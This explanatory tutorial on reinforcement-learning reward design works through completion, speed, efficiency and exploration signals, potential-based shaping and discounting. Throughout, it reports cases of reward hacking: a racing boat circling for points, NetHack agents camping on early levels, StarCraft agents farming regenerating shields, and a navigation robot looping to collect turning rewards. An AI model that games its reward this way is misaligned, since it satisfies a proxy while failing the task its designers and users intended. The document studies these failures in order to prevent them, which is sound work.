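# Designing reward functions for agents: balancing speed, completion, efficiency and exploration

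## What a reward function does

Reinforcement learning trains a program by trial and error. The program acts, and the reward function, a rule the designer wrote, turns each result into a number. A learning algorithm then adjusts the program so that later attempts earn larger totals. The reward function is the algorithm's only description of the task, so anything the designer wanted but left out of it has no effect on training.

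Jack Clark and Dario Amodei described the best-known case of this in OpenAI's *Faulty reward functions in the wild* (2016). They had trained a program to play CoastRunners, a boat-racing video game. Players take the aim to be finishing the race quickly, preferably ahead of the other boats, but the game gives points for hitting targets along the route, not for progress round the course. The researchers used the game's score as the reward, assuming that a high score would go with finishing. The boat found an isolated lagoon where it could turn in a large circle and repeatedly knock over three targets, timing its turns to hit them just as they reappeared. It kept catching fire, crashed into other boats and went the wrong way on the track. It never finished the race, but it scored on average 20 percent more than human players.

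The learning algorithm had worked correctly. Its only feedback was points, and circling the lagoon earned more of them than a boat can earn by completing the course normally.

### The vocabulary

The agent is the program that acts, and the environment is everything it acts on. In the boat race, the environment is the water, the track, the targets and the other racers. At each time step, the agent receives a description of its situation, called the state (its position, its speed, which targets are standing), and picks an action, such as steering left. The environment then produces a new state and a reward, a single number that may be positive, negative or zero. The agent's rule for picking actions is its policy, which gives each action a probability in every state. Training consists of changing the policy. An episode is one run from a starting state to an end, such as one race, and a complete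 attempt during training is also called a rollout.

The algorithm does not aim at the next reward alone. It aims at the return, which in the simplest case is the sum of all rewards in the episode:

G = r₁ + r₂ + r₃ + … + r_T

where T is the last step. Invented numbers show what this meant for the boat. If the targets along the whole course come to 300 points, and each circle of the lagoon brings in 30, then the eleventh circle puts the circling boat ahead of one that raced properly.

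Most tasks involve chance, so a policy is judged by its expected return, the average over the many episodes it could produce. In *Reward (Mis)design for Autonomous Driving*, Knox, Allievi and colleagues (2021) write this as J(π) = E[G], where π is the policy and G is the return, and point out that any such formula ranks all possible policies. Changing the formula usually changes the ranking. A perfect learning algorithm finds the top-ranked policy, whether or not that policy is sensible.

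Designers often shrink rewards that come late. They pick a discount factor, γ, between 0 and 1, and multiply each reward by γ once for every step of delay:

G = r₁ + γr₂ + γ²r₃ + …

With a discount factor γ of 0.99, a reward of 100 at step 20 adds 100 × 0.99¹⁹, or about 83, to the return. At step 50 it adds about 61. With γ at 0.9, the same two rewards add about 13.5 and 0.6, so a reward of 100 for finishing at step 50 adds less than a reward of 1 at the first step. The discount factor is therefore part of what the designer is asking the agent to do, as well as a setting of the algorithm.

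### Why designers rarely train on what they want

The task metric measures what the designer wants and should be the basis for judging the finished agent. In CoastRunners, it would have been whether the boat finished the race and how fast. The training reward is the number that the learning algorithm maximises. OpenAI used the game score as both, since the game was part of an internal benchmark for comparing learning systems on racing games. On score alone, that benchmark would have ranked the circling boat above the human players.

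Training only on the task metric fails in many tasks because the agent almost never succeeds by accident. *AI Finds A Way* (Dharna, Lu and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of NetHack, a 1987 dungeon game in which the player must fetch an amulet from the bottom of a maze full of monsters and carry it back to the surface. A program can easily detect that event, but it is so rare that an agent with no other reward has nothing to learn from. Success can be very rare even in small tasks. If it takes 20 correct moves in a row, and an untrained agent picks at random among four moves each time, about one attempt in 1.1 trillion succeeds. Every other attempt earns no reward, so the algorithm cannot tell a near miss from an attempt that went wrong at the start.

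A reward of this kind is sparse, meaning that it stays at zero, or at some other fixed value, except at a few rare events. A dense reward gives the agent different numbers at most steps according to how well it is doing. In an example from *Continual Learning* (2020), a robot earns one point for putting a basketball in the basket. That rule is easy to write, but there are so many ways to throw a ball that the robot may take a very long time to earn its first point. Rewarding throws that land closer would help, but it would take more design work and create more chances to get the design wrong. *On Reward Structures of Markov Decision Processes* (2023) (a Markov decision process is the formal name for the set-up of states, actions and rewards above) frames this as a trade-off in which sparse rewards are easy to specify accurately but hard to learn from, while dense rewards give more feedback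 but are harder to specify accurately.

How much a sparse reward hinders learning depends on the task. In *Autonomous Diffractometry Enabled by Visual Reinforcement Learning* (2026), an agent learned to bring a crystal to a target orientation under each kind of reward. The dense reward scored the direction and size of each turn and added 100 points when the crystal reached the target. The sparse reward subtracted 1 point per step, whatever the agent did, and added the same 100 points at the target. Across five training runs, the agent learned more slowly with the sparse reward but performed just as well by the end of training. An agent can catch up this way only if it sometimes reaches the target by chance while still untrained, which an untrained agent in NetHack does not. *Revisiting Sparse Rewards for Goal-Reaching Reinforcement Learning* (2024) applies the same idea by using the initial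 policy's performance to predict whether an agent can learn a minimum-time task from scratch.

When success is too rare, designers add a shaping reward, which is extra reward for intermediate progress. Knox and colleagues found shaping in 13 of the 19 publications they reviewed on reinforcement learning for self-driving cars. They attribute its appeal partly to delayed feedback, since much of the value of a drive depends on whether the car arrives, minutes or hours after the decisions that mattered. Shaping rewards rely on rules of thumb about good driving, which have exceptions. For example, one of the reward functions penalised changing lanes, which would discourage a car from moving away from a pedestrian who is behaving unpredictably. Knox and colleagues also warn that shaping can visibly speed up learning while lowering the best performance the agent can reach, and the designer may notice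 only the faster learning. Some forms, including potential-based shaping, are guaranteed not to lower that best performance.

### Four signals, and how they pull

Designers rarely care only about progress. Suppose a household robot has four rooms to clean before its owner comes home. A completion signal rewards finishing the task or its required parts, such as 30 points for each clean room. A speed signal makes an earlier finish worth more, here by subtracting 1 point per minute until the robot returns to its dock. A discount factor, a time bonus or a deadline would also be a speed signal. An efficiency signal penalizes the use of resources such as battery power, water and detergent. An exploration signal rewards the robot for reaching places or trying actions that are new to it, such as going behind the sofa or using the narrow brush for the first time. The designer usually gives each signal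 a weight and adds them into one number.

Speed and completion conflict first. Three of the rooms take 10 minutes each, and the fourth, which is full of furniture, takes 35. If the robot cleans all four, it earns 120 points and loses 65 for time, which leaves 55. If it docks after the first three, it earns 90 and loses 30, which leaves 60. The best policy under this reward therefore leaves the fourth room dirty every day. If each room is worth 40 points instead of 30, cleaning all four leaves 95 points and stopping after three leaves 90, so the robot finishes the job, although what the owner wants hasn't changed.

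People often use "efficient" to mean both fast and economical, but here speed refers to time elapsed and efficiency to resources used. Knox and colleagues also separate the two in their list of what matters in driving, where time spent and fuel burned are different items. Suppose the robot can clean an ordinary room in 10 minutes at full power, using 30 watt-hours of battery, or in 15 minutes at low power, using 20. If it loses 1 point per minute and 0.1 points per watt-hour, it loses 13 points a room at full power and 17 at low power, so it uses full power. At 0.6 points per watt-hour, the losses are 28 and 27, so it switches to low power. At 1 point per watt-hour, they are 40 and 35. Both exceed the 30 points it gets for a clean room, so the robot scores highest by never leaving its dock. The battery penalty was meant to influence how the robot cleans, but it is now large enough to stop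 it from cleaning.

Exploration competes with the other three signals for a different reason, because its benefit comes later, if at all. Trying a new route through the flat takes time and battery power now, and the new route is probably worse than the old one. If the penalties for using time and power are large from the start of training, the robot may settle on the first route that works and never learn that a door into the hall would halve the trip. In that case, exploring would eventually have improved both speed and efficiency. It can also improve completion, since a robot that never tries the fourth door cannot clean the fourth room. But if the robot gets more reward for opening unfamiliar cupboards than for mopping, it will open cupboards instead of mopping.

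Reward signals also leave some things out entirely. *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (Amodei, Olah et al., 2016) describes two hypothetical office cleaning robots, one that knocks over a vase to clean faster and another that experiments with mopping strategies and puts a wet mop in an electrical outlet. The reward does not include the vase, so the algorithm gives it no value, and even a small gain in speed is enough to justify breaking it.

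### Reward hacking

An agent is reward hacking when it earns high training reward in a way that fails the designer's purpose. In an early definition, Amodei and colleagues described an objective that allows a clever, easy solution which formally maximises it but perverts the designer's intent. In their example, a robot rewarded for seeing no mess in an office might switch off its own vision or cover the mess with something opaque. Krakovna, Uesato and colleagues at DeepMind called the same behaviour specification gaming in 2020. Reward hacking is closely related to Goodhart's law, the observation that a measure stops being a good measure once people make it a target.

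Dharna and colleagues trace reward hacking to two overlapping sources. One is a flawed reward, where the agent follows the rules of the environment but the scoring favours the wrong thing. In NetHack, for example, designers who cannot train on the amulet commonly train on the game's score, which also rewards killing monsters, collecting gold and going deeper. In a 2021 NetHack competition, many high-scoring agents learned to stay on the early levels and kill monsters instead of trying to get further. *Specification gaming* (Krakovna, Uesato and colleagues, 2020) describes a smaller case, in which a robot arm was supposed to stack a red block on a blue one. Its reward depended on the height of the red block's bottom face, so the arm turned the block upside down instead of stacking it.

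The other source is a flawed environment. Even when the reward is reasonable, a glitch in the simulated world can let the agent skip the intended task. For example, a simulated robot that should have learned to walk hooked its legs together and slid along the ground. A designer fixes a flawed reward by changing what the agent earns points for, and fixes a glitch by correcting the bug or adding a rule that everyone had taken for granted.

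CoastRunners shows why the border is blurred. Krakovna and colleagues class it as bad shaping because the extra rewards for hitting targets changed the best policy from racing to circling. Dharna and colleagues doubt that the boat would have learned to circle if the course had lacked a lagoon or the targets had been placed slightly differently. Both accounts fit the facts. The same reward function might have produced an ordinary racing boat on another track, so a designer cannot judge a reward function without looking at the agent's environment.

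Whether such behaviour counts as a failure depends on the purpose. The boat's behaviour in the lagoon is a success if the aim is to test how well an algorithm can raise a score, as Krakovna and colleagues acknowledge about games used as benchmarks, but it is useless to someone who wants a boat that races. Krakovna and colleagues add that a poorer algorithm might never find the intricate solution that a very good one finds, and so might end up closer to what the designer intended. The same reward function can therefore produce acceptable behaviour with one algorithm and fail with a better one.

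## Rewarding completion

The household robot earns 30 points for each clean room, which rewards milestones. The designer could instead give a single reward once all four rooms are clean, or a small reward for every square metre the robot mops. This choice affects how quickly the agent starts to learn, what work it can leave undone, and which rewards it can collect twice.

### A single payment at the end

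An agent rewarded only at the end of a task learns to pass the designer's test for completion, however loose that test is. In *OVRL-v2*, Yadav, Majumdar and colleagues (2023) trained simulated robots to find the place in an unfamiliar house that matches a given photograph. The usual completion reward for this task is given when the robot chooses the action "stop" within a set distance of the place. Requiring the stop action prevents a robot from being rewarded for passing through the right spot without recognising it. But the reward doesn't depend on which way the robot faces, so a robot that stops with its back to the sofa in the photograph still receives the full reward. Yadav and colleagues note that a robot usually goes to an object in order to handle it, and so ought to be looking at it.

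A single reward for completion is hard to collect repeatedly, because the episode ends when the agent earns it. However, the agent may never earn it. In the earlier example of 20 correct moves in a row, an untrained agent succeeded about once in 1.1 trillion attempts. Even after a success, the algorithm still has to determine which earlier actions helped, which researchers call the credit assignment problem.

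### Milestones

Milestones shorten the stretch the agent has to get right by luck. Suppose the 20-move task gives a reward after every fifth correct move. An agent that picks at random among four moves gets five right about once in 1,024 attempts. Once it can repeat those five reliably, it needs roughly another 1,024 attempts to find the next five, so the four stretches together take about 4,100. A real agent needs more than one success to learn each stretch, so the true figure is higher, but still far below a trillion.

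If an agent can earn reward without finishing the task, it may earn more by not finishing. This led the agents in the 2021 NetHack competition to "camp", as Dharna and colleagues call it, on the early levels, although the score also rewarded going deeper.

A calculation with made-up figures shows how camping can earn more than descending. On the early levels, the agent earns 20 points every 100 turns and has a 1 percent chance of dying in that time. It survives for about 100 such stretches on average and earns about 2,000 points. Deeper down, it earns 50 points every 100 turns, but its chance of dying is 5 percent, so it survives for about 20 stretches and earns about 1,000 points. The bonus for going down would have to exceed 1,000 points for descending to earn more. The calculation leaves out the amulet because an agent that has never found it has no evidence that it is worth anything.

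Required steps should therefore earn more reward than optional ones, both individually and in total for the same amount of time. Suppose a task has three required steps worth 10 points each and eight optional steps worth 5 each, and the agent has time for only one set. Although each required step is worth twice as much as an optional one, the agent earns 40 points from the optional steps and only 30 from the required ones. If the designer cuts the optional steps to 2 points each, they total 16 points, and the agent does the required steps instead.

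An agent may also be able to collect the reward for the same milestone many times. Dharna and colleagues give the example of rewarding a player for collecting items along a path to keep it there. If the items reappear, as the targets did in the CoastRunners lagoon, the agent can earn more by waiting for them than by moving on. Rewarding each milestone only once per episode prevents this. It requires a record of which milestones the agent has already reached, and the agent should have access to that record. Otherwise, a situation where the reward is still available can look identical to one where it has already been collected, and the algorithm can only learn an average of their values.

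### Progress at every step

With a dense progress reward in the 20-move task, a random agent's first move would earn some reward one time in four, so the algorithm could learn from almost every attempt. Progress rewards also give agents the most opportunities to farm reward, because an agent can often undo progress and make it again. For example, Ng, Harada and Russell reported in 1999 that a football-playing robot rewarded for touching the ball learned to stand next to it and vibrate.

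The same thing happened in the StarCraft Multi-Agent Challenge, a set of small battles from the video game StarCraft II in which a separate agent controls each unit of one army. The designers rewarded the agents for damage to enemy units, measured as lost hit points or shield points. One race in the game, the Protoss, has shields that recover over time. Mikayel Samvelyan, one of the designers, told Dharna and colleagues that when the agents had the chance to eliminate a Protoss unit, they instead repeatedly let its shields recover and then damaged them again.

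If an enemy has 80 hit points and 80 shield points, and destroying it adds a bonus of 50, the agents can earn 210 points by destroying it, but only once. They earn 80 points each time they drain its shield, so after three rounds they have earned 240 and can keep going. A larger bonus increases the number of rounds before farming earns more than destroying the enemy, but it prevents farming only if the battle ends before then.

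The designer could instead give points only when the enemy's remaining strength falls below its lowest level so far, so that removing the same shield again earns nothing. This applies the once-only rule to a quantity that changes gradually, and it requires a record of that lowest level. Alternatively, the designer could subtract points as the shield grows back. The agent then gains 80 points and loses 80 in each round, and the designer needs to know only the enemy's strength before and after each step. In general, an agent should never earn points for something it can undo and repeat, unless it loses as many points by undoing it as it earned by doing it.

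### Potential-based shaping

Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*, worked out an exact form for this kind of subtraction. The designer gives every state s a score, Φ(s), known as its potential, which should be higher the closer the state is to success. When the agent moves from state s to state s′, it receives its ordinary reward plus

F(s, s′) = γΦ(s′) − Φ(s)

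where γ is the discount factor that the algorithm already uses. Moving to a better state generally earns points, and moving back loses them.

A three-step episode shows what this adds to the return. The agent passes through states s₀, s₁, s₂ and s₃. The return multiplies the second step's reward by γ and the third step's by γ², so the shaping adds

[γΦ(s₁) − Φ(s₀)] + γ[γΦ(s₂) − Φ(s₁)] + γ²[γΦ(s₃) − Φ(s₂)]

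Multiplying out the brackets produces γΦ(s₁) once with a plus sign and once with a minus sign. The same goes for γ²Φ(s₂). Those terms cancel, leaving γ³Φ(s₃) − Φ(s₀). In an episode of T steps, all the terms in between cancel in the same way, which mathematicians call telescoping:

F₁ + γF₂ + … + γᵀ⁻¹F_T = γᵀΦ(s_T) − Φ(s₀)

The total shaping reward depends only on where the episode starts, where it ends and how long it lasts. The agent doesn't choose its starting state, so Φ(s₀) has the same average for every policy. If the designer sets the potential to zero at the end of the episode, the term γᵀΦ(s_T) disappears. The shaping then changes every policy's expected return by the same amount, so the best policy without shaping is still the best with it.

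The argument also works from the middle of an episode. Let Q(s, a) be the expected return from taking action a in state s and acting as well as possible afterwards. Forbes, Villalobos-Arias and colleagues (2024), in *Potential-Based Intrinsic Motivation*, explain how shaping turns this into Q(s, a) − Φ(s). Since Φ(s) depends on the state but not on the action, the action that was best in that state is still the best.

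In *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*, Ng, Harada and Russell also prove a converse, that any change to the rewards other than potential-based shaping or rescaling by a positive factor may make a worse policy rank first, unless the designer knows more about the environment. Other bonuses can still be harmless in a particular task, for instance because they are too small to change the ranking. *Invariance in Policy Optimisation* (2022) extends the result by characterising all the changes that preserve the best policies in a given task. Potential-based shaping is useful because a designer can rely on it without that detailed knowledge.

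### A loop with and without it

A robot starts four steps from its charging dock. Docking earns 10 points and ends the episode, which otherwise ends after 100 steps. To help the robot learn, the designer adds 1 point for each step towards the dock and subtracts nothing for steps away from it. Rewards are not discounted.

A robot that goes straight to the dock earns 14 points, 4 for its steps and 10 for docking. A robot that takes one step forward and one step back until time runs out earns 50 points for its 50 forward steps, so the best policy is now to avoid the dock.

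For potential-based shaping, the designer can set Φ to minus the number of steps remaining to the dock, so Φ is −4 at the start and 0 at the dock. A step forward now earns 1 point and a step back loses 1. The robot that goes straight to the dock still earns 14 points. The shuttling robot's steps cancel out, and it ends with 4 points only because the designer sets the potential to zero when time runs out.

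| Behaviour | Docking reward alone | Plus 1 point per step nearer | Plus potential-based shaping |
|---|---|---|---|
| Goes straight to the dock | 10 | 14 | 14 |
| Shuttles until time runs out | 0 | 50 | 4 |

Potential-based shaping leaves the gap between the two robots at 10 points, the same as with no shaping. It also leaves the gap unchanged when rewards are discounted. With γ at 0.99, the docking reward is worth 9.70 to the robot that goes straight there, and shaping still adds exactly 4 to both totals.

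Without discounting, the shaping rewards must add up to zero around any path that returns to its starting state (Brown University course slides, 2024). *AI Safety Gridworlds* (Leike, Martic and colleagues, 2017) includes a miniature version of CoastRunners that breaks this rule. A boat is supposed to sail clockwise round a small track, and it earns 3 points whenever it enters an arrow tile in the direction of the arrow. It can earn just as much by moving back and forth over a single arrow tile. Leike and colleagues suggest that one way to understand the problem is that the reward is not potential-based.

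That diagnosis is right about the back-and-forth movement, but a potential based on the boat's position wouldn't make the boat race either. A full lap ends where it began, so its shaping rewards also add up to zero. A designer who wants laps has to reward them through the task reward itself. Leike and colleagues judge the boat by its total clockwise movement minus its total anticlockwise movement. That measure would work as the task reward, since every move backwards cancels the reward for the move forwards.

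### The bicycle and the image navigator

In an early case of an agent going in loops to collect reward, Randløv and Alstrøm (1998) trained an agent to balance a simulated bicycle and drive it to a goal 1,000 metres away. The goal was much too far for an untrained rider to reach by luck, so *Learning to Drive a Bicycle Using Reinforcement Learning and Shaping* also rewarded the agent for moving towards it. According to Forbes and colleagues, the agent learned to ride in small circles, which could earn it unlimited reward without ever reaching the goal.

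A bicycle riding in a circle moves towards the goal for part of the way and away from it for the rest. Circling can increase the total reward only if the penalty for moving away is smaller than the reward for moving closer. With a potential based on distance to the goal, the rewards and penalties balance, so the agent gains nothing by circling for longer. Ng and colleagues traced several well-known shaping bugs to rewards that were not potential-based, and described how to construct potentials from distances and from subgoals.

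Yadav and colleagues met the same problem 25 years later in image navigation. They began with a reward function by Al-Halah, Ramakrishnan and Grauman, who wanted the robot to finish near the goal and facing it. It gave 5 points for stopping within 1 metre of the goal and another 5 for stopping while facing it. It also gave a progress reward for turning towards the goal, but only within 1 metre of it.

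Yadav and colleagues' robot learned never to end the episode. It entered the circle facing away from the goal, earned points by turning towards it, and walked out again. There was no penalty for turning away outside the circle, so it turned round and went back in. The reward function measured angles in radians, so each 30-degree turn towards the goal added about 0.52 points, while each time step subtracted only 0.01. Twenty such turns earned more than the 10 points for finishing properly, and an episode could last up to 1,000 steps. The reward function also gave points for getting closer to the goal, but it subtracted points for moving away, so this part added up to zero over a round trip.

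The robot found the loop after about 300 million steps of training. Its training reward then rose sharply, while its success rate in unfamiliar houses dropped. Yadav and colleagues suspect that earlier researchers missed the flaw because it appears only in large enough experiments.

To fix this, they treated the angle as 180 degrees everywhere outside the circle and rewarded changes in that angle. The robot still earns points by entering the circle and turning towards the goal, but it loses all of them if it leaves. They trained the same large network with each reward function. The success rate rose from 76.5 percent with the original to 82.0 percent with the new one, and a score that also credits shorter routes rose from 44.1 to 58.7. These results come from the point in each run where the success rate was highest, so they understate how badly the robot did by the end of the run with the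 original reward.

The correction mattered most for the stronger agent. With a smaller network of a different type, the success rate was almost the same under both reward functions (60.6 and 59.9 percent), though the route score improved from 27.9 to 33.5.

### Conditions and limits

The guarantee depends on the potential being zero when the episode ends. Otherwise the leftover term, γᵀΦ(s_T), varies with the agent's final position, which the agent can influence. For example, the robot might start 10 metres from its dock, which is behind a wall. One route round the wall gets it to the dock 3 times in 10 and otherwise brings it back to where it started. It can instead walk up to the wall, 1 metre from the dock in a straight line, and wait there until time runs out. If docking earns 10 points, the route earns 3 points on average and waiting earns none.

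The designer now adds shaping with a potential of minus the straight-line distance to the dock, but forgets to set it to zero at the end of the episode. Ignoring discounting, shaping adds 10 points when the robot docks, 9 when it waits at the wall and none when it ends up back at the start. The route round the wall is now worth 0.3 × 20, or 6 points, and waiting is worth 9, so the robot learns to wait. If the final potential is set to zero, shaping adds 10 points in every case. The route round the wall is then worth 13 points and waiting is worth 10, so the route is the better choice again. Forbes and colleagues credit this correction to Grzes (2017), and it applies however the episode ends, including when time runs out.

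Yadav and colleagues' reward function has a leftover of this kind because the distance and angle terms don't reset when the robot stops. The leftover rewards the robot for finishing near the goal and facing it. The completion signal rewards the same things, so the leftover probably does little harm in that task.

The proof holds for any potential, including one that points the wrong way, so the potential also has to be sensible to help. In the wall example, straight-line distance would draw the robot to the wall many times before it found the way round, even with the correct ending. Yadav and colleagues used geodesic distance, which follows the paths the robot can take. The simulator can calculate this distance from its map of the house and use it in the reward, even though the robot receives only camera images.

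In principle, the ideal potential for a state is the highest return an agent can expect from there. Ng, Harada and Russell suggested this choice and found that it sped up learning in a small grid. It helps because Q(s, a) − Φ(s) is then zero for the best action and negative for every worse one, so the agent can recognise a good action without looking further ahead. A designer who knew these returns would have little need to train an agent, but even a rough estimate can help.

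Many algorithms keep an estimate of Q(s, a) for every state and action and correct it with experience. In *Potential-Based Shaping and Q-Value Initialization are Equivalent*, Wiewiora proves that adding potential-based shaping leads to the same corrections throughout training as leaving the rewards alone and starting the estimates higher by Φ(s). The potential is in effect the designer's first guess, and a bad guess has to be unlearned. According to a textbook from the University of Queensland, potential-based shaping can slow learning as well as speed it up.

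Even adding a constant to the potential can slow learning. With γ at 0.99, suppose the designer adds 100 to the potential of every state except the end. The robot loses an extra point on each ordinary step and an extra 100 points on the step that ends the episode. The discounted total of these losses is exactly 100 in every episode, so the best policy doesn't change. But an inexperienced robot that reaches the dock for the first time earns 10 points and loses about 100, and it may take many more episodes to learn that it loses no less by staying away.

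Some progress rewards are difficult to write as a potential. In 2015, Harutyunyan and colleagues published a method for converting a broad class of rewards into that form. According to Forbes and colleagues, Behboudian and colleagues later proved that the method preserved the best choice only for the first action of an episode. Behboudian and colleagues proposed gradually reducing the shaping reward's weight to zero during training. This protects the final policy, but the agent trains partly without shaping, and the designer has to decide how soon to withdraw it. Forbes and colleagues extend potential-based shaping to rewards that depend on the agent's history, including many novelty bonuses.

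None of these methods can correct a task reward that reinforces the wrong behaviour. If camping on the early levels earns the highest score in NetHack, it is still the best policy after the designer adds a potential that rises with depth. The agent may go deeper for a while early in training, because the rewards for descending arrive immediately, but it will return to camping as its estimates improve. A designer who wants the agent to descend needs to change which policy is best, for example by adding a one-time reward for reaching each new level, larger than what the agent could earn by staying where it is.

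## Rewarding speed and efficiency

Speed and efficiency signals are meant to change which policy is best, so that quick or economical policies rank above slow or wasteful ones, whereas potential-based shaping leaves the best policy unchanged. But these signals can also favour policies that fail more often or never attempt the task.

Suppose a delivery robot has two routes across a building site. The safe route takes 100 steps and succeeds 95 percent of the time. The risky route takes 40 steps and succeeds 80 percent of the time. A delivery earns 1 point. A failed attempt earns nothing, takes as long as a successful one and ends the episode. With no speed signal, the safe route earns an average of 0.95 points and the risky route 0.80.

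### Four ways to reward an early finish

A step penalty subtracts a fixed amount, c, at every step. An attempt that lasts T steps and succeeds with probability p is then worth

p − cT

The risky route saves 60 steps but lowers the probability of success by 0.15, so the two routes tie when the per-step penalty c satisfies 60c = 0.15, or c = 0.0025. Both are then worth 0.70. With any larger penalty, the risky route is better. A designer who picks 0.004 because it looks small therefore favors a route that saves 60 steps but fails on 15 more deliveries in every hundred.

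Discounting favors an early finish without a penalty, because the point for delivery is worth less with each step of delay. With a discount factor of γ, the safe route is worth 0.95γ⁹⁹ and the risky one 0.80γ³⁹. They are equal when γ⁶⁰ = 0.80/0.95, so γ is about 0.9971. The risky route is better when γ is below that value.

Raising the completion reward weakens the effect of a step penalty but not that of discounting. If a delivery earns 100 points instead of 1, the step penalty has to reach 0.25 before it changes the robot's route, but the critical discount factor is still 0.9971.

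A time bonus adds an amount to the reward for success that shrinks as time passes. If it starts at B and falls in a straight line to zero at step 200, an attempt is worth

p × (1 + B(1 − T/200))

The routes are equally good with a bonus of about 0.91, which shrinks by roughly 0.0045 for each step of delay. That reduction is nearly twice the step penalty at which the preferred route changes. A robot that fails loses the whole bonus, whereas a step penalty applies to successful and failed attempts alike, so a bonus encourages less risk than a step penalty that reduces the reward by the same amount per step.

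A deadline gives full reward up to a cut-off and nothing after it. With a cut-off at step 100, the robot takes the safe route, but moving the cut-off to step 99 makes that route worthless, so the robot switches. A deadline also gives the robot no reason to finish in 41 steps rather than 98.

| Speed signal | Safe route | Risky route |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.95 | 0.80 |
| Step penalty of 0.002 | 0.75 | 0.72 |
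| Step penalty of 0.004 | 0.55 | 0.64 |
| Discount factor of 0.999 | 0.86 | 0.77 |
| Discount factor of 0.99 | 0.35 | 0.54 |
| Time bonus of 0.5 | 1.19 | 1.12 |
| Time bonus of 2 | 1.90 | 2.08 |
| Deadline at step 60 | 0 | 0.80 |
| Step penalty of 0.002 and discount factor of 0.999 | 0.67 | 0.69 |

In the last row, the penalty of 0.002 and the discount factor of 0.999 together change the robot's route, although neither does so alone. A designer who adds a step penalty to an algorithm that already discounts therefore needs to check the combined effect of the two speed signals.

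All these figures apply only if a failed attempt ends the episode. If the robot could return to the start and try again, it could take the risky route twice in 80 steps and succeed 96 percent of the time, which beats the safe route even without a speed signal. A robot trained in a simulator that resets it without penalty after a fall therefore learns to take too much risk for the real world, where it will have only one chance.

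### The effective horizon

A discount factor is hard to judge by eye, since 0.99 and 0.999 look almost the same. Designers often convert it into a number of steps. An agent that earns 1 point at every step forever has a discounted return of

1 + γ + γ² + … = 1/(1 − γ)

The effective horizon for a discount factor γ is 1/(1 − γ) steps, which is 100 steps for γ = 0.99 and 1,000 for γ = 0.999. It also equals the average length of an episode that has a probability of 1 − γ of ending after each step, so discounting at 0.99 is like training the agent in episodes with a 1 percent chance of ending after each step.

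Rewards beyond the horizon still count. With a discount factor γ of 0.99, a reward 100 steps away keeps about 37 percent of its value. *Nonparametric General Reinforcement Learning* (2016) defines the horizon more strictly, as the number of steps needed to cover all but a fraction ε of the total discount weight. This equals log ε / log γ, rounded up. When γ is 0.99, covering 95 percent of the weight takes 299 steps.

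Discounting can still lead an agent to choose badly when its effective horizon is longer than the task. The delivery robot's critical discount factor, 0.9971, corresponds to an effective horizon of about 350 steps. With any shorter horizon, the robot takes the risky route, even though the safe route takes only 100 steps.

Discounting shrinks later losses as well as later rewards. *Adaptive Multi-Horizon Reinforcement Learning* (Samiei, Precup and Masset, 2026) gives an example in which one branch yields 10 points immediately and the other yields 0, then 50, then −50. With discount factor γ, the second branch is worth 50γ − 50γ². Without discounting, this is zero, so the agent should take the 10 points. At γ = 0.5 it is 12.5, so the agent takes the branch that ends in a loss. A low discount factor can therefore produce risky behaviour even when the reward function fully penalises the harm,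 if the harm comes late enough.

The horizon in seconds also depends on how long a step lasts. With γ at 0.99, the horizon is about 100 steps, or about 7 seconds at 15 decisions per second. If the designer quadruples the decision rate without changing γ, the horizon falls to under 2 seconds, and the agent discounts future rewards four times as fast. Raising γ to its fourth root, about 0.9975, keeps the discount per second the same. Dividing any step penalty by four does the same for the penalty per second.

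### When the discount factor is a learning setting

Many designers choose a discount factor because training goes well with it, without deciding how much they value speed. Lowering the discount factor can help when data are limited, because the algorithm's estimate of an action's value then depends less on distant future events and is less noisy. Amit, Meir and Ciosek (2020), in *Discount Factor as a Regularizer in Reinforcement Learning*, showed that for several algorithms, lowering it is equivalent to adding a regularisation term, a penalty that discourages a model from fitting noise. How much this helps depends on the amount and kind of data.

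Discounting has the side effect of favoring speed. If the delivery robot's designer sets γ to 0.99 to stabilize training and adds no speed signal to the reward, the risky route is worth 0.54 and the safe one 0.35.

A discount factor can safely be lower when rewards are closer together. Samiei and colleagues trained agents in small grid worlds and compared their total undiscounted reward. When the agent had to collect 40 scattered items in up to 5,000 steps, the best effective horizon was only 16 steps, or 32 when the items were spread more widely, because there was usually another item nearby. In a world with four rooms, where most of the reward came from a jackpot that disappeared after 2,116 steps, the best horizon was 128 steps.

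The Atari game *Skiing* needs a long horizon because the agent receives its reward, based on the total time, only at the end. The player must ski downhill through every gate as fast as possible, and each missed gate adds five seconds (Puigdomènech Badia, Piot and colleagues, 2020). With γ at 0.99, a gate missed 1,000 steps before the finish has about 0.004 percent of its full effect on the return. Agent57, the agent introduced in the same paper, trains a family of policies with discount factors from 0.99 to 0.9999 and gradually learns which to use in each game, judging them by the undiscounted game score. Designers can then use the discount factor to help the agent learn without changing how its play is judged. Agent57 was the first deep reinforcement learning agent to beat the standard human benchmark on all 57 Atari games, though it also included other improvements.

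Discounting can have the same side effect on language models. *ProCredit* (Ma, Zhu et al., 2026) found that discounting made tool-using agents take fewer turns and fail more of the hard tasks.

### What a step penalty does to learning

A step penalty can help an agent find the goal in the first place. Suppose the agent starts by estimating that every action is worth zero. If it earns a reward only at the goal, its estimates stay at zero until it gets there, so it has no reason to favor actions it hasn't tried. With a penalty of 1 per step, each action it tries soon looks worse than the untried ones, so it moves on to those.

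*Designing Rewards for Fast Learning* (2022) recounts a 1993 analysis by Koenig and Simmons of agents whose value estimates start at zero. With a goal reward, the time such an agent needs to learn good behaviour can grow exponentially with the number of states. With a step penalty, it grows at most in proportion to the number of actions times the square of the number of states. *Stochastic Resetting Accelerates Reinforcement Learning Beyond Random Search* (2026) reports a related result in MountainCar, a standard test in which a weak car must rock back and forth to get out of a valley. When the car lost 1 point per step, finding the goal no longer limited learning, and returning the car to its start at random moments made little difference.

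However, a step penalty is still a sparse reward. In *Revisiting Sparse Rewards for Goal-Reaching Reinforcement Learning*, a simulated two-jointed arm had to bring its fingertip to a target. Agents with a distance reward learned faster than agents that lost 1 point per step until they reached the target. But the final policies trained on the step penalty reached the target about three times as fast on the easier version and twice as fast on the harder one, and they stayed on it for longer.

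One likely reason is that the distance reward gave the arm little incentive to be fast. It gave 1 point for each step on the target in a 1,000-step episode, so an arm that arrived 10 steps earlier gained about 1 percent. With the step penalty, the return depended only on the length of the attempt.

### Quitting early

Early in training, the delivery robot succeeds only 20 percent of the time, even on the safe route. With a step penalty of 0.0025, an attempt has an expected return of 0.20 − 0.25, or −0.05. If the robot can end the episode at once, by choosing a "stop" action or driving into a wall, quitting is the better policy because it loses almost nothing.

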